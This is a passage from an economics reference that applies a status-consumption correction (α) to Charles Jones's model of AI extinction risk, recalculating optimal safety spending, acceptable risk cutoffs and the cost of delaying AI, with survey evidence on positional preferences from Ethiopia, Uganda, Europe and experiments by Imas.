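Fairness could also explain the gap in the survey. Saving species benefits everybody, so a student may resent being the only one to pay. Davis and Skott accept this and point out that people would still pay more for a shared programme, whatever their reason. That is true for such programmes, but it does not help to correct a value of life based on wages, because a worker who accepts lower pay for a safer job is the only one who gets the extra safety. If the gap comes from fairness, using it as α would raise the value of life too much.

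The wording may have mattered too. Students who paid alone said what they would give up, while the others said what "we" should give up. People are often more generous in their opinions about policy than with their own money.

Status cannot explain why willingness to pay rose from 5.7 to 10.8 percent, because everyone shared the cost equally in both cases. Davis and Skott suggest that people compare their income with what they had before, so a slower rise hurts less than a cut. A few tenths of a percentage point may also have sounded small to some students. Losing 0.3 points of growth forever reduces the value of future income by 9 percent if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate by 3 points, as Davis and Skott assume, but by 23 percent if the gap is only 1 point. The 10.8 percent therefore depends on a conversion that the students did not see.

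The framing is still relevant to AI, because going slower would mostly mean giving up growth that people have not yet had, and they might accept a larger sacrifice in that form. But this would be a reason for caution separate from status. Attributing the whole gap between 4.5 and 10.8 to status would give an α of 0.59, far more than the comparison between paying alone and paying together supports.

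### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones's 2025 model calculates how much of GDP society should spend on reducing the risk from AI. Growth is not part of this choice, so the correction for status has to be applied to the value of life. The $10 million value of life is a private value, but everyone shares the cost of the spending, so the figure has to be divided by 1 − α, where α is the status share.

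Jones's main case is a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. One full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Because the danger comes ten years from now, the model counts only 30 of a person's 40 remaining years and discounts them slightly, which lowers the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 122. With a curvature of 2 for shared cuts in consumption, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, satisfies

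e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)² / (1 − α).

The left side rises with s because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side falls because people have less left to consume. Setting α to 0 gives Jones's answer of 15.8 percent of GDP.

| Extinction risk without spending | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 10.7% | 13.9% | 18.2% |
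| 1% | 15.8% | 18.2% | 21.3% | 25.5% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 25.5% | 28.5% | 32.6% |

*Best share of GDP to spend each year for ten years. This reference's own calculation from Jones's model.*

An α of one third raises the value of life from $10 million to $15 million. At that value, the formula gives a justified spending level of 20.2 percent of GDP, which matches Jones's own result.

At a risk of 1 percent, an α of 0.4 raises the value of life by two thirds but spending by only about one third. Most of the removable risk is already gone by then, so the extra money lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67 to 0.61 percent. If coworkers make up half of the reference group, the best share to spend is 18.9 percent instead of 21.3 percent.

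Status has a larger effect when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2 percent, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, but with α = 0.4 it rises to 3.8 percent of GDP. Jones also ran the model with millions of combinations of assumptions, and optimal spending was zero in a third of them, mainly because the risk was low or hard to reduce.

Government spending on protection from asteroids suggests a much lower value of life. The economist Joshua Gans reports that Judy Chevalier, at the conference where Jones presented the paper, calculated that this spending implies a value of about $750,000. Taxpayers share the cost, so the figure would need no correction for status, and at that value the optimal spending on a 1 percent risk in Jones's model would be zero. But asteroid budgets are weak evidence of what people would pay to stay alive, since few voters know how large the danger is or what the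 government spends on it.

Growiec and Prettner find that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove even a probability of doom of about 1 percent. They derive the value of life by setting utility to zero at subsistence, not from wages, so dividing it by 1 − α would be a mistake. With logarithmic utility and ratio comparisons, status scales down the utility of all shared consumption above subsistence by the same factor. This reduces the utility lost to extinction and the utility given up to prevent it in equal proportion, so the amount worth paying doesn't change.

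## Whether AI-driven growth would be more positional than past growth

The working value of α = 0.4 comes mostly from comparing people whose incomes differ modestly, in economies like today's. In Jones's main case, AI multiplies consumption by 55. Nobody has measured α in a society that rich, and it may change as consumption grows.

### Adding up a changing α

With logarithmic utility and ratio comparisons, every doubling of consumption has the same private value. The gain from shared growth is then a sum over proportional steps:

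social gain = sum of (1 − α) × Δ ln c,

where Δ ln c is the size of each step and α is the positional share at that point. Suppose consumption doubles three times, and α is 0.3 during the first doubling, 0.4 during the second and 0.5 during the third. Each doubling adds 0.69 to ln c, so the social gain is 0.69 × (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.25. That is the same as if α had been 0.4, its average, all along. Using the starting value of 0.3 throughout would give 1.46, which is 17 percent too high.

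The average α therefore determines how much better off people are at the end. If extra consumption loses value faster than under logarithmic utility, the early steps get more weight. If each doubling were worth half as much as the one before, the weighted average in this example would be 0.36.

Whether to run the AI for one more year depends on α at that moment, because society has already received the earlier gains.

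### Farmers in Ethiopia and Uganda

Hirsch expected status to matter more as societies got richer. This could happen even if people never came to care more about status. Suppose some extra consumption gives a poor family 90 units of benefit from food and shelter and 10 from status, so α, the status share of the benefit, is 0.1. If growth reduces the direct benefit of the same extra consumption to 15 and the status benefit stays at 10, α rises to 0.4.

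Surveys in very poor places fit this account. Akay, Martinsson and Medhin (2010), in *Does Relative Position Matter in Poor Societies?*, gave 94 farmers in northern Ethiopia the same kind of choices that the students in Costa Rica faced. More than 60 percent would not give up 130 birr out of a yearly income of 2,990 birr to live where the average income was 1,300 birr lower, which implies an α below 0.1. The mean α for income was 0.16, or 0.27 when the researchers predicted it from the farmers' characteristics.

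For comparison, Akay and colleagues cite means of 0.28 for farmers in Vietnam, 0.45 for the Costa Rican students and 0.59 to 0.71 for a random sample of Swedes.

*Positionality in Uganda* (Treuter 2012), a bachelor's thesis, surveyed 232 households and found an even lower mean for income, about 0.05. It was 0.04 in a village and 0.07 in Kampala, the capital. The mean for weddings was about 0.1. In the first question about income, the respondent earned the same in both imaginary societies, and two thirds of respondents preferred the one where other people earned more.

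These low values could be misleading if the surveys asked about the wrong reference group. *Positional Concerns among the Poor* (Akay, Andersson and colleagues, 2014) tested this by asking 260 residents of Addis Ababa to compare themselves with six groups: friends, neighbours, relatives, colleagues, people of the same age and everyone else in the city. α was low for all six. After controlling for personal characteristics, the study found that α was clearly above zero only for people of the same age.

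The pattern across countries is less reliable than the averages suggest. The Swedish students in the earlier survey had a mean α of 0.35, so two Swedish samples differ from each other by more than the Vietnamese farmers differ from the Costa Rican students. Germans gave fewer positional answers than Costa Rican students, although Germany is much richer. Ethiopian farmers with higher incomes were no more positional than the rest.

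Poor farmers may also want rich neighbours because, where few people have insurance, families rely on each other after a bad harvest, and a neighbour with money can help. α might then rise as banks and insurers take over this role, but the rise would end once they had done so. α could therefore be much higher in an apartment in Stockholm than on a farm in Ethiopia, but it wouldn't follow that a further 55-fold increase would raise it again.

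### Exclusivity and human provenance

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that AI will make standard goods so cheap that spending will shift towards things whose value depends on who made them or on who can't have them.

Imas uses farming as a precedent. It employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Farms produce more than ever, but people can eat only so much, so food takes a smaller share of their budgets. Imas expects the same to happen to whatever AI automates. Spending would move to care, teaching, hospitality and handmade goods, where customers pay partly for a human being's involvement. He also expects more spending on exclusivity, because the desire to have what others lack is hard to satisfy.

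Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, measured this desire by offering people a custom T-shirt. In some sessions everyone could buy one, while in others the experimenter rolled a die and publicly barred some participants from buying. Those who could still buy one were willing to pay a median of $5, compared with $2.50 when nobody was barred, and the average was nearly 50 percent higher.

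The doubling may partly reflect the public setting, since everyone in the room saw who had lost out. In an anonymous online version, 100 people stated what they would pay for an art print if all of them could buy it and if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median was 50 percent higher when only 60 could buy it.

Another online experiment tested whether it mattered how much the excluded people wanted the print. Participants offered more as the number of barred people rose, both when they had heard that the others wanted the print more than they did and when they had heard nothing about the others. Exclusion had no such effect when participants knew that the others wanted it less, so rarity alone does not explain the higher offers.

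In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas had people bid on art prints that existed either as a single copy or as many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-made art. Exclusivity accounted for about 31 percent of the price of a unique human-made print (44/144) and about 17 percent for an AI-made one (21/121). Imas and Mandel attribute the difference to anything made with AI seeming reproducible, however few copies exist.

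This result supports Imas's prediction about spending, since buyers who want exclusivity have a reason to choose human work. It also suggests that AI-made goods are less positional than human-made ones, and AI would mostly increase the supply of AI-made goods.

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, doubts the prediction about spending. In a comment on Imas's essay, he points out that the rich seem always to have spent a larger share of their money than the poor on things like human performers. Yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, spend close to none of their money on performers. Trammell attributes this to inventors continually creating other things to buy. If he is right, what today's billionaires buy is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once AI has invented still more.

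Imas's partial answer is that factories replaced artisans when most households could barely afford even factory goods, and he expects handmade goods to recover once factory goods cost almost nothing. But incomes in rich countries have been far above that level for decades, so the recovery should already be visible in the data. There is some sign of it. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. But this compares rich and poor households at one date, which is the kind of evidence Trammell warns about.

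### Why spending on exclusive goods differs from α

Even if Imas is right about spending, α may rise only a little, because people also enjoy exclusive goods for their own sake and compare their ordinary goods with other people's. If α is 0.3 for ordinary goods and 0.5 for exclusive ones, tripling the exclusive share of each extra dollar from 20 to 60 percent raises the overall α from 0.34 to 0.42.

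Much of what Imas expects people to buy isn't exclusive. He describes how Starbucks automated its cafés, regretted it and hired more baristas, and how its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups with keeping customers in the cafés. A friendly note is pleasant even if every customer gets one, and so is a patient nurse or a teacher who knows each child.

A preference for human work can depend on comparison with AI work without depending on status. Columbia Business School reports an experiment in which people valued art with an AI label 62 percent less than art they believed a human had made. The human label raised the value only when people saw the two kinds side by side. They were comparing pictures, and that comparison doesn't prevent everyone from owning human-made ones.

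The satisfaction of owning something exclusive may not cancel out completely when everyone gets richer. If 100 people each own a different one-of-a-kind print, each has something the other 99 lack. Imas and Madarász's experiments can't show how much satisfaction would remain, because the people they barred got nothing comparable. Those people would probably envy the owner less if they had unique prints of their own, and the experiments suggest that an owner's pleasure depends on this envy.

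### Evidence that richer countries are less positional

The broadest test of Hirsch's prediction contradicts it. In *On relative income and life satisfaction*, Johan Graafland (2025) used survey data from 101 countries and found that relative income affected life satisfaction less in rich countries than in poor ones, while absolute income affected it more. Both differences imply a lower α in rich countries. The result held when he split the countries into four income groups and when he measured relative income in other ways.

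*Reference Income and Subjective Well-being*, which covers 35 European countries from 2010 to 2024, points in the opposite direction. Higher incomes among similar people went with lower well-being in the richer countries but higher well-being in the poorer ones. Someone in a poorer country may take other people's success as a sign that their own income will soon rise, which could hide a dislike of falling behind. The two findings conflict, but Graafland's deserves more weight on this question because the sample covers a much wider range of incomes.

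Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (2026), found that income rank was linked to how people rated their lives in both rich and poor countries. The paper is inconsistent about which group had the stronger link, so it doesn't show whether status matters more as countries get richer. The link varied much more with a country's values than with its wealth. It was three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least, and 80 percent weaker in the countries where people volunteered and helped strangers the most than in those where they did so the least.

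Graafland also found that relative income mattered less where people trusted each other and more where incomes were unequal. AI could therefore raise α by making incomes more unequal, even if greater wealth by itself lowered it. However, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found no consistent effect of inequality in their data.

AI might also change which goods people consume. A drug that stops migraines relieves the pain whether or not the neighbours have it. Earlier surveys found health and safety to be among the least positional goods, so growth that consisted mainly of better medicine should have a low α. (Longer lives are counted separately in the risk calculation, as extra years.) Health is probably still somewhat positional, though. In an experiment on overwork, Obst (2025) found positional effects for health, education and private pensions, and a good's visibility did not predict these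 effects.

### New goods and measured growth

New kinds of goods also complicate the growth rate, g, from which the rule subtracts status. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that measured growth can be too low or too high as a guide to how much better life is getting. Statisticians calculate it by weighting the growth in the quantity of each good by that good's share of spending:

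measured growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity).

Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output rising 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People are better off because they have the same food as before, plus music. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1 percent. If music had never been invented, measured growth would have stayed at 5 percent, but people would have been worse off.

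The g in the risk rule should measure what growth is worth to people, including new goods that the statistics miss. Suppose AI brings measured growth of 6 percent a year and new goods that people value as much as another 4 percent of consumption. Then g is 10 percent before any correction for status. If α is 0.4, the correction lowers the gain to 6 percent. Leaving out the new goods would lower it to 3.6 percent, and the AI would seem worth running only at a much lower risk.

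Goods in fixed supply have the opposite effect on the statistics. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artifacts and the human touch among the things that could permanently hold back measured growth, and puts the chance of such a bottleneck at about one in three. The number of beaches doesn't rise, so they add nothing to measured growth even if people spend half their income on them. If AI pushes spending towards such goods, the shift Imas predicts will appear mainly as a lower g.

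Raising α to account for the same shift could therefore count it twice. Suppose people spend half their money on human-made goods with an α of 0.6, whose quantity grows by 1 percent a year. They spend the other half on machine-made goods with an α of 0.3, whose quantity grows by 19 percent. Measured growth is 10 percent. A person who alone became richer would buy more of both, so a survey would find an α of 0.45. But machines supply nearly all of the growth that people share. Weighted by how much each kind of good adds to growth, α is

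(0.5 × 1% × 0.6 + 0.5 × 19% × 0.3) / 10% = 0.315.

In this economy, about 32 percent of the gain from shared growth would be lost to status effects. So AI-driven growth could be less positional than the society it benefits.

### How a changing α affects the acceptable risk

A gradual rise in α can still greatly affect the decision to run AI. Take Jones's main case again (g/δ = 10 and v = 6 today), with logarithmic utility. Suppose α starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 for each unit of ln c, or about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in consumption.

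The Ethiopian survey suggests roughly the same rate. In 2002, income per person in Ethiopia was about 2 percent of the American level, a gap of 3.9 units of ln c. If α rises from the farmers' mean of 0.16 to 0.4 over that gap, it rises by 0.06 per unit. If it starts from the higher estimate of 0.27, it rises by 0.03 per unit.

Let x stand for ln c. The value of a year of life grows by the sum of the shared gains so far:

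v = 6 + 0.8x − 0.025x².

The AI should stop when v reaches 10 × (1 − α), which is now 8 − 0.5x. This happens when x is about 1.59, which takes 16 years at 10 percent growth. Consumption is then 4.9 times today's level, and the total extinction risk is 1 − e^(−0.159), or about 15 percent, compared with 22 percent if α stays at 0.2.

| Change in α per unit of ln c | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | α at the end | Total risk |
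|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 11 | 3.2 times today's | 0.31 | 11% |
| +0.05 | 16 | 4.9 times | 0.28 | 15% |
| 0 | 25 | 12 times | 0.20 | 22% |
| −0.02 | 32 | 24 times | 0.14 | 27% |
| −0.05 | 44 | 81 times | 0 | 36% |

*This reference's own calculation from Jones's model, with α starting at 0.2 and never falling below zero.*

α rises only from 0.20 to 0.28 in the second row, but by then the gain from another year barely exceeds the expected loss. After 16 years, another year of AI would bring a gain of 0.080 years of consumption if α were still 0.2, and an expected loss of about 0.073. With α at 0.28, the gain is only 0.072, and it no longer exceeds the loss.

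In the last row, the acceptable risk is higher than the 33 percent in Jones's model without a correction for status. Once α reaches zero, further growth counts in full, but v is still lower than it would have been without status, so people have less to lose by continuing.

A planner who wrongly expected α to stay at 0.2 would not lose much. If α is rising by 0.05 per unit, running the AI for 25 years raises expected welfare by 1.8 percent compared with never using it, while stopping after 16 years raises it by 2.5 percent.

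The future path of α can also affect whether to start running the AI. If α is 0.4 today, the first year's gain equals its expected loss. The AI should then stay off if α remains constant or rises. If α fell by more than 0.06 per unit of ln c, later years would bring larger gains, and the AI would be worth running.

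## The one-time gamble, the shape of utility and longer lives

In the main case of the year-by-year model, a positional share of 0.4 was enough to keep AI switched off, but that result depended on an assumed risk of 1 percent a year. Jones's one-time gamble gives the risk cutoff δ*, the highest probability of extinction worth accepting, without assuming a level of risk.

Subtracting status can't bring this cutoff to zero unless α is 1, because faster growth otherwise still leaves everyone somewhat better off. With some utility functions, subtracting status even raises the cutoff.

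Jones left relative consumption out of this model too, so the corrected cutoffs are this reference's calculations. They use the published parameters of 2 percent annual growth without AI, 10 percent annual growth with it, 1 percent mortality, and a total discount of 2 percent a year. The value of a year of life, v, is 6 and comes from private choices, so only the benefit from growth needs correcting.

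### Ordinary growth is positional too

A society that refuses AI still grows at 2 percent a year, and part of the gain from that growth is also status. The correction therefore applies to both futures.

Let today's consumption be 1, and choose the units of utility so that one extra unit of consumption is worth 1 to a person who gains alone. A year of life then has a utility of 6 today. If α is 0.4, a small gain that everyone shares adds only 0.6 per unit. With logarithmic utility, a year of life after t years of growth at rate g has a utility of 6 + 0.6gt, so welfare is

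∫₀^∞ e^(−0.02t) × (6 + 0.6gt) dt = 6/0.02 + 0.6g/0.02² = 300 + 1,500g.

This gives 330 without AI and 450 with it. The cutoff is 1 − 330/450, or 27 percent. Without status, the same calculation gives 350 and 550, and a cutoff of 36 percent. (The published 35 percent is slightly lower because it uses a curvature of 1.01.)

Discounting status cuts the gain from AI by 40 percent, from 200 to 120. The cutoff falls by only about a quarter because the loss from each percentage point of risk also falls, from 5.5 to 4.5. That loss is 1 percent of the level of welfare with AI.

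A modeller who corrected only the future with AI would compare 350 with 450 and get a cutoff of 22 percent. The same mistake can be worse with a curvature of 2. Under the difference comparison, it would make welfare exactly 325 in both futures, so AI would seem not to be worth any risk.

### When utility has a ceiling

Under the difference comparison (c − αz), with γ = 2 and α = 0.4, utility on a path that everyone shares is 6.6 − 0.6/c. It equals 6 today, and the first shared unit of growth adds 0.6, as before. Welfare is

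∫₀^∞ e^(−0.02t) × (6.6 − 0.6e^(−gt)) dt = 330 − 0.6/(0.02 + g).

Welfare is 315 without AI and 325 with it, so the cutoff is 3.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when α is zero. In a singularity, where AI delivers infinite consumption at once, welfare would be 330 and the cutoff would be 4.5 percent, compared with 7.1 percent without status. Status lowers the ceiling on utility from 7 to 6.6, so infinite wealth for everyone would improve an average American year by a tenth instead of a sixth.

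The ratio comparison (c/z^α) leads to the opposite result. With the same γ and α, utility on the shared path is 7 − 1/c^0.6. This also equals 6 today, and the first shared unit again adds 0.6. Welfare is

∫₀^∞ e^(−0.02t) × (7 − e^(−0.6gt)) dt = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.6g).

Welfare is 318.75 without AI and 337.5 with it. The cutoff rises from 4.9 to 5.6 percent, and from 7.1 to 8.9 percent in a singularity.

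The two comparisons give the same value for the first bit of growth but different values for later growth. Under the ratio comparison, a curvature of 2 applies to someone who gains alone, so doubling only that person's consumption cuts the value of a further unit to a quarter. If everyone's consumption doubles, the value of a further shared unit falls only to about a third, because the higher average makes each person feel poorer than if they had gained alone, and they value the next unit more. The curvature for shared growth is therefore 1.6.

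With less curvature, utility takes longer to approach its ceiling. At 2 percent growth, the remaining gap halves every 35 years if nobody cares about status, but every 58 years if α is 0.4. A society without AI then spends longer well below the ceiling, so the gain from AI rises from 16.7 to 18.75.

| α | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2, difference comparison | γ = 2, ratio comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
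| 0 | 36.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 32.0% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.4 | 26.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.6 | 20.0% | 2.1% | 5.7% |

*Risk cutoffs for 10 percent growth. This reference's own calculation from Jones's model.*

The cutoff in the last column peaks near α = 0.6 and then falls to zero as α approaches 1. In a singularity, the cutoff keeps rising because infinite consumption reaches the ceiling for any α below 1. This rise is an artifact of assuming infinite consumption. If α were 0.99, consumption would have to double a hundred times to halve the gap to the ceiling. The 8.9 percent for a singularity is therefore less reliable than the 5.6 percent for 10 percent growth.

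### Private and shared curvature

The results depend on more than whether people compare by differences or by ratios, because setting γ to 2 means something different in each case. Under the difference comparison, 2 is the curvature for shared growth, and the average person's private curvature is 3.3. Under the ratio comparison, 2 is the private curvature.

If the shared curvature is 2, both comparisons give exactly the same cutoff, 3.1 percent. If the private curvature is 2, both raise the cutoff, and the difference comparison raises it more.

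| What the curvature of 2 describes | Shared curvature | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No status effects (α = 0) | 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Shared gains, either comparison | 2 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Private gains, ratio comparison | 1.6 | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| Private gains, difference comparison | 1.2 | 13.3% | 27.8% |

*This reference's own calculation. α is 0.4 in every row except the first.*

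For the last row, utility on the shared path is 9 − 3/c^0.2, and welfare is

∫₀^∞ e^(−0.02t) × (9 − 3e^(−0.2gt)) dt = 450 − 3/(0.02 + 0.2g).

The result is extremely sensitive to α. At α = 0.5, the shared curvature falls to 1 (logarithmic utility) and the cutoff for 10 percent growth reaches 24 percent.

A formula in Johansson-Stenman and Sterner covers both comparisons and the cases between and beyond them:

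shared curvature = (1 − α) × private curvature + α × ω.

The parameter ω (omega) describes how a person trades their own consumption against other people's. It is 0 for the difference comparison and 1 for the ratio comparison. With α = 0.4 and a private curvature of 2, the shared curvature is 1.2 + 0.4ω.

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner know of no direct estimates of ω, but they assume that people want to consume more when others consume more, as in Duesenberry's account of saving. This implies that ω, and therefore the shared curvature, is no higher than the private curvature. With a private curvature of 2 and α = 0.4, the cutoff for 10 percent growth must then be at least 3.1 percent, and it reaches 13.3 percent when ω is zero. Subtracting status lowers the original cutoff of 4.9 percent only near the bottom of that range.

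### What the evidence on curvature measures

Most evidence on curvature comes from people's own financial decisions. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner cite estimates of 2.5 to 3 for people who hold stocks and 1 to 1.2 for people who hold bonds. Another study they cite found a mean above 3 but a median of 0.9. These estimates are closer to private curvature, because an investor whose shares collapse gets poorer while most of the neighbours don't.

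*Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) reports people's choices between lotteries and between imagined societies. The median curvature of utility was between 2 and 3. If 2.5 is a private value, the original model gives a cutoff of 2.9 percent. With α = 0.4, the cutoff rises to 3.5 percent under the ratio comparison and 6.7 percent under the difference comparison.

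Some estimates probably mix private and shared curvature. When an economy booms, a household's consumption tends to rise along with its neighbours'. An estimate of curvature based on how households spread their spending over time may therefore include some of the shared effect, and a full adjustment for α would then overcorrect. Measuring curvature and the positional share in the same people would help. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues did this in their experiments about imaginary grandchildren, where they measured both risk aversion and concern for relative income.

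Jones prefers a curvature above 1 because lower values would justify extreme risks for a singularity. A singularity in the model makes everyone rich together, so this is an argument about shared curvature. A curvature of 2 in the original model can therefore need opposite corrections, depending on where it came from. A planner who chooses 2 for Jones's reason should use the corrected cutoff of 3.1 percent, while a planner who takes 2 from investors' behaviour should use 5.6 percent or more.

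Growiec and Prettner raise a related problem. Their standard utility function uses one parameter to set both how people trade consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, but these two attitudes can differ. A person might accept an income that varies over time but be unwilling to gamble with everyone's survival, and correcting for status would not reveal this difference.

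They also suggest that a curvature of 1 or less could partly reflect how the decision will be made, since a few unusually risk-tolerant people might decide to deploy the technology. Even if that prediction is right, it is a poor reason to use those people's curvature when calculating what would be best for everyone.

### Does the evidence favour ratios?

The difference comparison describes individuals poorly. Utility is undefined for anyone whose consumption falls below αz, which is 40 percent of the average when α = 0.4. People just above that level would be extremely averse to small losses. With γ = 2, private curvature is 10 for someone at half the average, 3.3 for someone at the average and 2.5 for someone at twice the average.

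Chue (2025), in *External Habit Persistence and Individual Portfolio Choice*, derives an odd prediction about investors from the same feature. If an investor's consumption must never fall below a benchmark based on what her colleagues consume, she has to own every stock that any of them holds, which few people do. Otherwise, a stock that a colleague owns and she doesn't, such as Air New Zealand, could soar and raise the benchmark beyond her reach. If colleagues also differ in wages or business income that nobody can insure, even copying their investments exactly can't guarantee that she stays above the benchmark.

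The prediction is so extreme partly because the model allows any stock to outperform the others by any amount. A version that let people fall below the benchmark with a large but finite penalty would avoid this prediction. The difference comparison has also explained the stock market as a whole well when economists treat the economy as a single investor. For individual behaviour, though, Chue considers the ratio comparison a promising replacement. The simple survey test that Alpizar and colleagues cite also favoured ratios.

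Everyone in Jones's model consumes the same amount, so nobody falls below the benchmark. The objection still matters because the figures for v and γ come from real people, many of whom live on far less than average. The ratio comparison is therefore the better default for converting private curvature into shared curvature, although the evidence is thin.

With a ratio comparison and α = 0.4, subtracting status raises the cutoff for 10 percent growth by less than one percentage point if private curvature is 2 or 3, and lowers it by ten points if utility is logarithmic. In either case, the choice of curvature changes the cutoff more than the correction does. The corrected cutoff is 35 percent at a private curvature of 0.9, the median in one of the studies above, and 2.4 percent at a curvature of 3.

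### Longer lives do not cancel

AI might also help people live longer. If everyone gains ten years, one person's extra years don't make another's less valuable, so this benefit should remain after the correction for status.

When AI halves mortality, as in Jones's more optimistic scenario, the total discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. A constant yearly benefit of 1 is then worth 1/0.015, or 66.7, compared with 50 before. This gain, which doesn't depend on α or γ, would alone justify a 25 percent risk of extinction, since 1 − 50/66.7 = 0.25.

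Adding consumption changes the answer only slightly. Under the difference comparison with γ = 2, welfare with AI becomes

∫₀^∞ e^(−0.015t) × (6.6 − 0.6e^(−0.10t)) dt = 6.6/0.015 − 0.6/0.115 = 434.8.

Welfare without AI is still 315, so the cutoff is 27.6 percent, down from 29.0 percent before the correction. The table also includes a case where AI halves mortality but growth stays at 2 percent.

| What AI brings besides halved mortality | α = 0 | α = 0.4, difference comparison | α = 0.4, ratio comparison |
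|---|---|---|---|
| No extra growth | 25.8% | 25.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% growth | 29.0% | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Singularity | 30.4% | 28.4% | 31.7% |

*This reference's own calculation, with γ = 2.*

Under the difference comparison, faster growth adds 3.2 percentage points to the cutoff before the correction and 2.0 points after it. The rest comes from longer lives. Under the ratio comparison, growth adds slightly more than in the original model, but longer lives still account for most of the cutoff.

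The shift is clearer with logarithmic utility. Without status, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 36 percent, and halved mortality alone justifies up to 28 percent. With α = 0.4, both cutoffs are about 27 percent, though the one for halved mortality is very slightly higher. If AI brings both benefits, setting α = 0.4 lowers the cutoff from 59 to 50 percent.

The benefit of faster growth can also be expressed as an equivalent gain in life expectancy, which is 100 years in the model without AI. With γ = 2 and no status effects, growing at 10 percent instead of 2 percent forever justifies the same risk as raising life expectancy to 110 years. With α = 0.4, the equivalent life expectancy is 106 years under the difference comparison and 112 under the ratio comparison. All three are far short of the 200 years that halved mortality would bring.

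Once status is subtracted, the case for accepting risk to get AI sooner therefore depends more on health than on consumption, unless lower shared curvature offsets the correction. Whether AI would halve mortality then matters more than whether growth would be 10 percent or much faster. An AI that made everyone rich but did little for medicine would justify risk only up to the smaller cutoffs, about 3 to 6 percent under the two standard comparisons with γ = 2.

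The correction matters even less to someone who gives the distant future more weight. If Jones's net discount rate falls from 1 percent to −0.45 percent and γ is 2, the cutoff for a singularity with halved mortality is 91.2 percent when α is zero and 91.1 percent under the difference comparison with α = 0.4. Almost the whole case for the gamble then comes from additional years of life.

### Could longer life itself be positional?

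Surveys such as the Dutch one by Wouters and colleagues suggest that people care less about being ahead of others in health than in income. If so, discounting for status would leave most of the gain from longer lives intact.

University of East London's *When health matters, status doesn't* reports two newer experiments with almost 400 people in France. Participants chose between getting the best outcome for themselves and coming out ahead of others. Many chose to be ahead when the question was unrelated to health, but information about health moved them towards the best personal outcome. Life expectancy, waiting times for surgery and health insurance were among the topics with the strongest effect. The choices were hypothetical, and some participants may have been reluctant to admit wanting to outlive their neighbours.

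Data on actual life satisfaction are less reassuring. Mujcic and Frijters, in *Conspicuous Consumption, Conspicuous Health, and Optimal Taxation*, followed 19,270 Australians from 2001 to 2009. People were more satisfied with their lives when they rated their own health highly, but less satisfied when peers of the same sex and similar age, education and region rated theirs highly. The effect of peers' health was about 40 percent as large as the effect of a person's own health in the simplest analysis, and nearly 60 percent as large when the researchers followed the same individuals over time. Interpreted like the income studies, these results imply that health has a positional share of 0.4 to 0.6.

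That reading is probably too literal. In the same simple analysis, peers' income has three times as large an effect as a person's own, which would mean that shared growth makes people worse off. Income surveys contain large errors, and Mujcic and Frijters warn that their estimates aren't strictly causal. Because peers' health has a larger effect than peers' income, they conclude that people compete more over health. But α depends on the ratio of the peer effect to the effect of one's own health or income, and by that measure income is more positional than health. The survey also asked how healthy people felt, not how long they expected to live.

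Even so, suppose that 40 percent of the value of a longer life came from outliving other people. The gain from halved mortality would then fall from 16.7 to 10 discounted years, and the risk that this gain alone justifies would fall from 25 to 17 percent.

This assumes that the years lost to extinction still count in full. If people value survival less when everyone shares it, the same discount applies to the years AI would add and the years extinction would take away. The discounts then cancel, and the cutoff returns to 25 percent.

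## What the correction does to the cost of delay

The risk cutoffs apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it, but society could also adopt it later, after more work on safety. Waiting postpones faster growth, so the loss from waiting depends on how much shared growth is worth. Subtracting the part of that value that comes from status makes the loss smaller.

### A five-year delay

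The one-time gamble here again uses logarithmic utility, growth of 2 percent a year before adoption and 10 percent after it, and a total discount of 2 percent a year. Suppose adopting AI today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. That risk is well below the cutoffs of 36 percent for α = 0 and 27 percent for α = 0.4, so adopting now is better than never adopting. Waiting five years may be better still if it lowers the risk far enough.

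Jones doesn't model delay, so the following figures are this reference's own calculations from his model.

1. If all goes well, AI raises welfare from 350 to 550, a gain of 200. With α = 0.4, it raises welfare from 330 to 450, a gain of 120.
2. With logarithmic utility, the switch to faster growth is worth the same whenever it happens. A five-year wait therefore delivers the same gain five years later, and discounting takes off 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. The wait costs 19.0 without status and 11.4 with it.
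3. Adopting today brings an expected loss from extinction of 10 percent of 550, which is 55. With α = 0.4, it is 10 percent of 450, or 45.
4. The wait breaks even if the expected loss from adopting later is 55 − 19.0 = 36.0. With α = 0.4, the figure is 45 − 11.4 = 33.6.
5. In five years, ordinary growth will have raised welfare with AI slightly, to 555 or 453. Discounted to today, these are worth 502 and 410. The break-even risk is therefore 36.0/502 = 7.2 percent without status and 33.6/410 = 8.2 percent with it.

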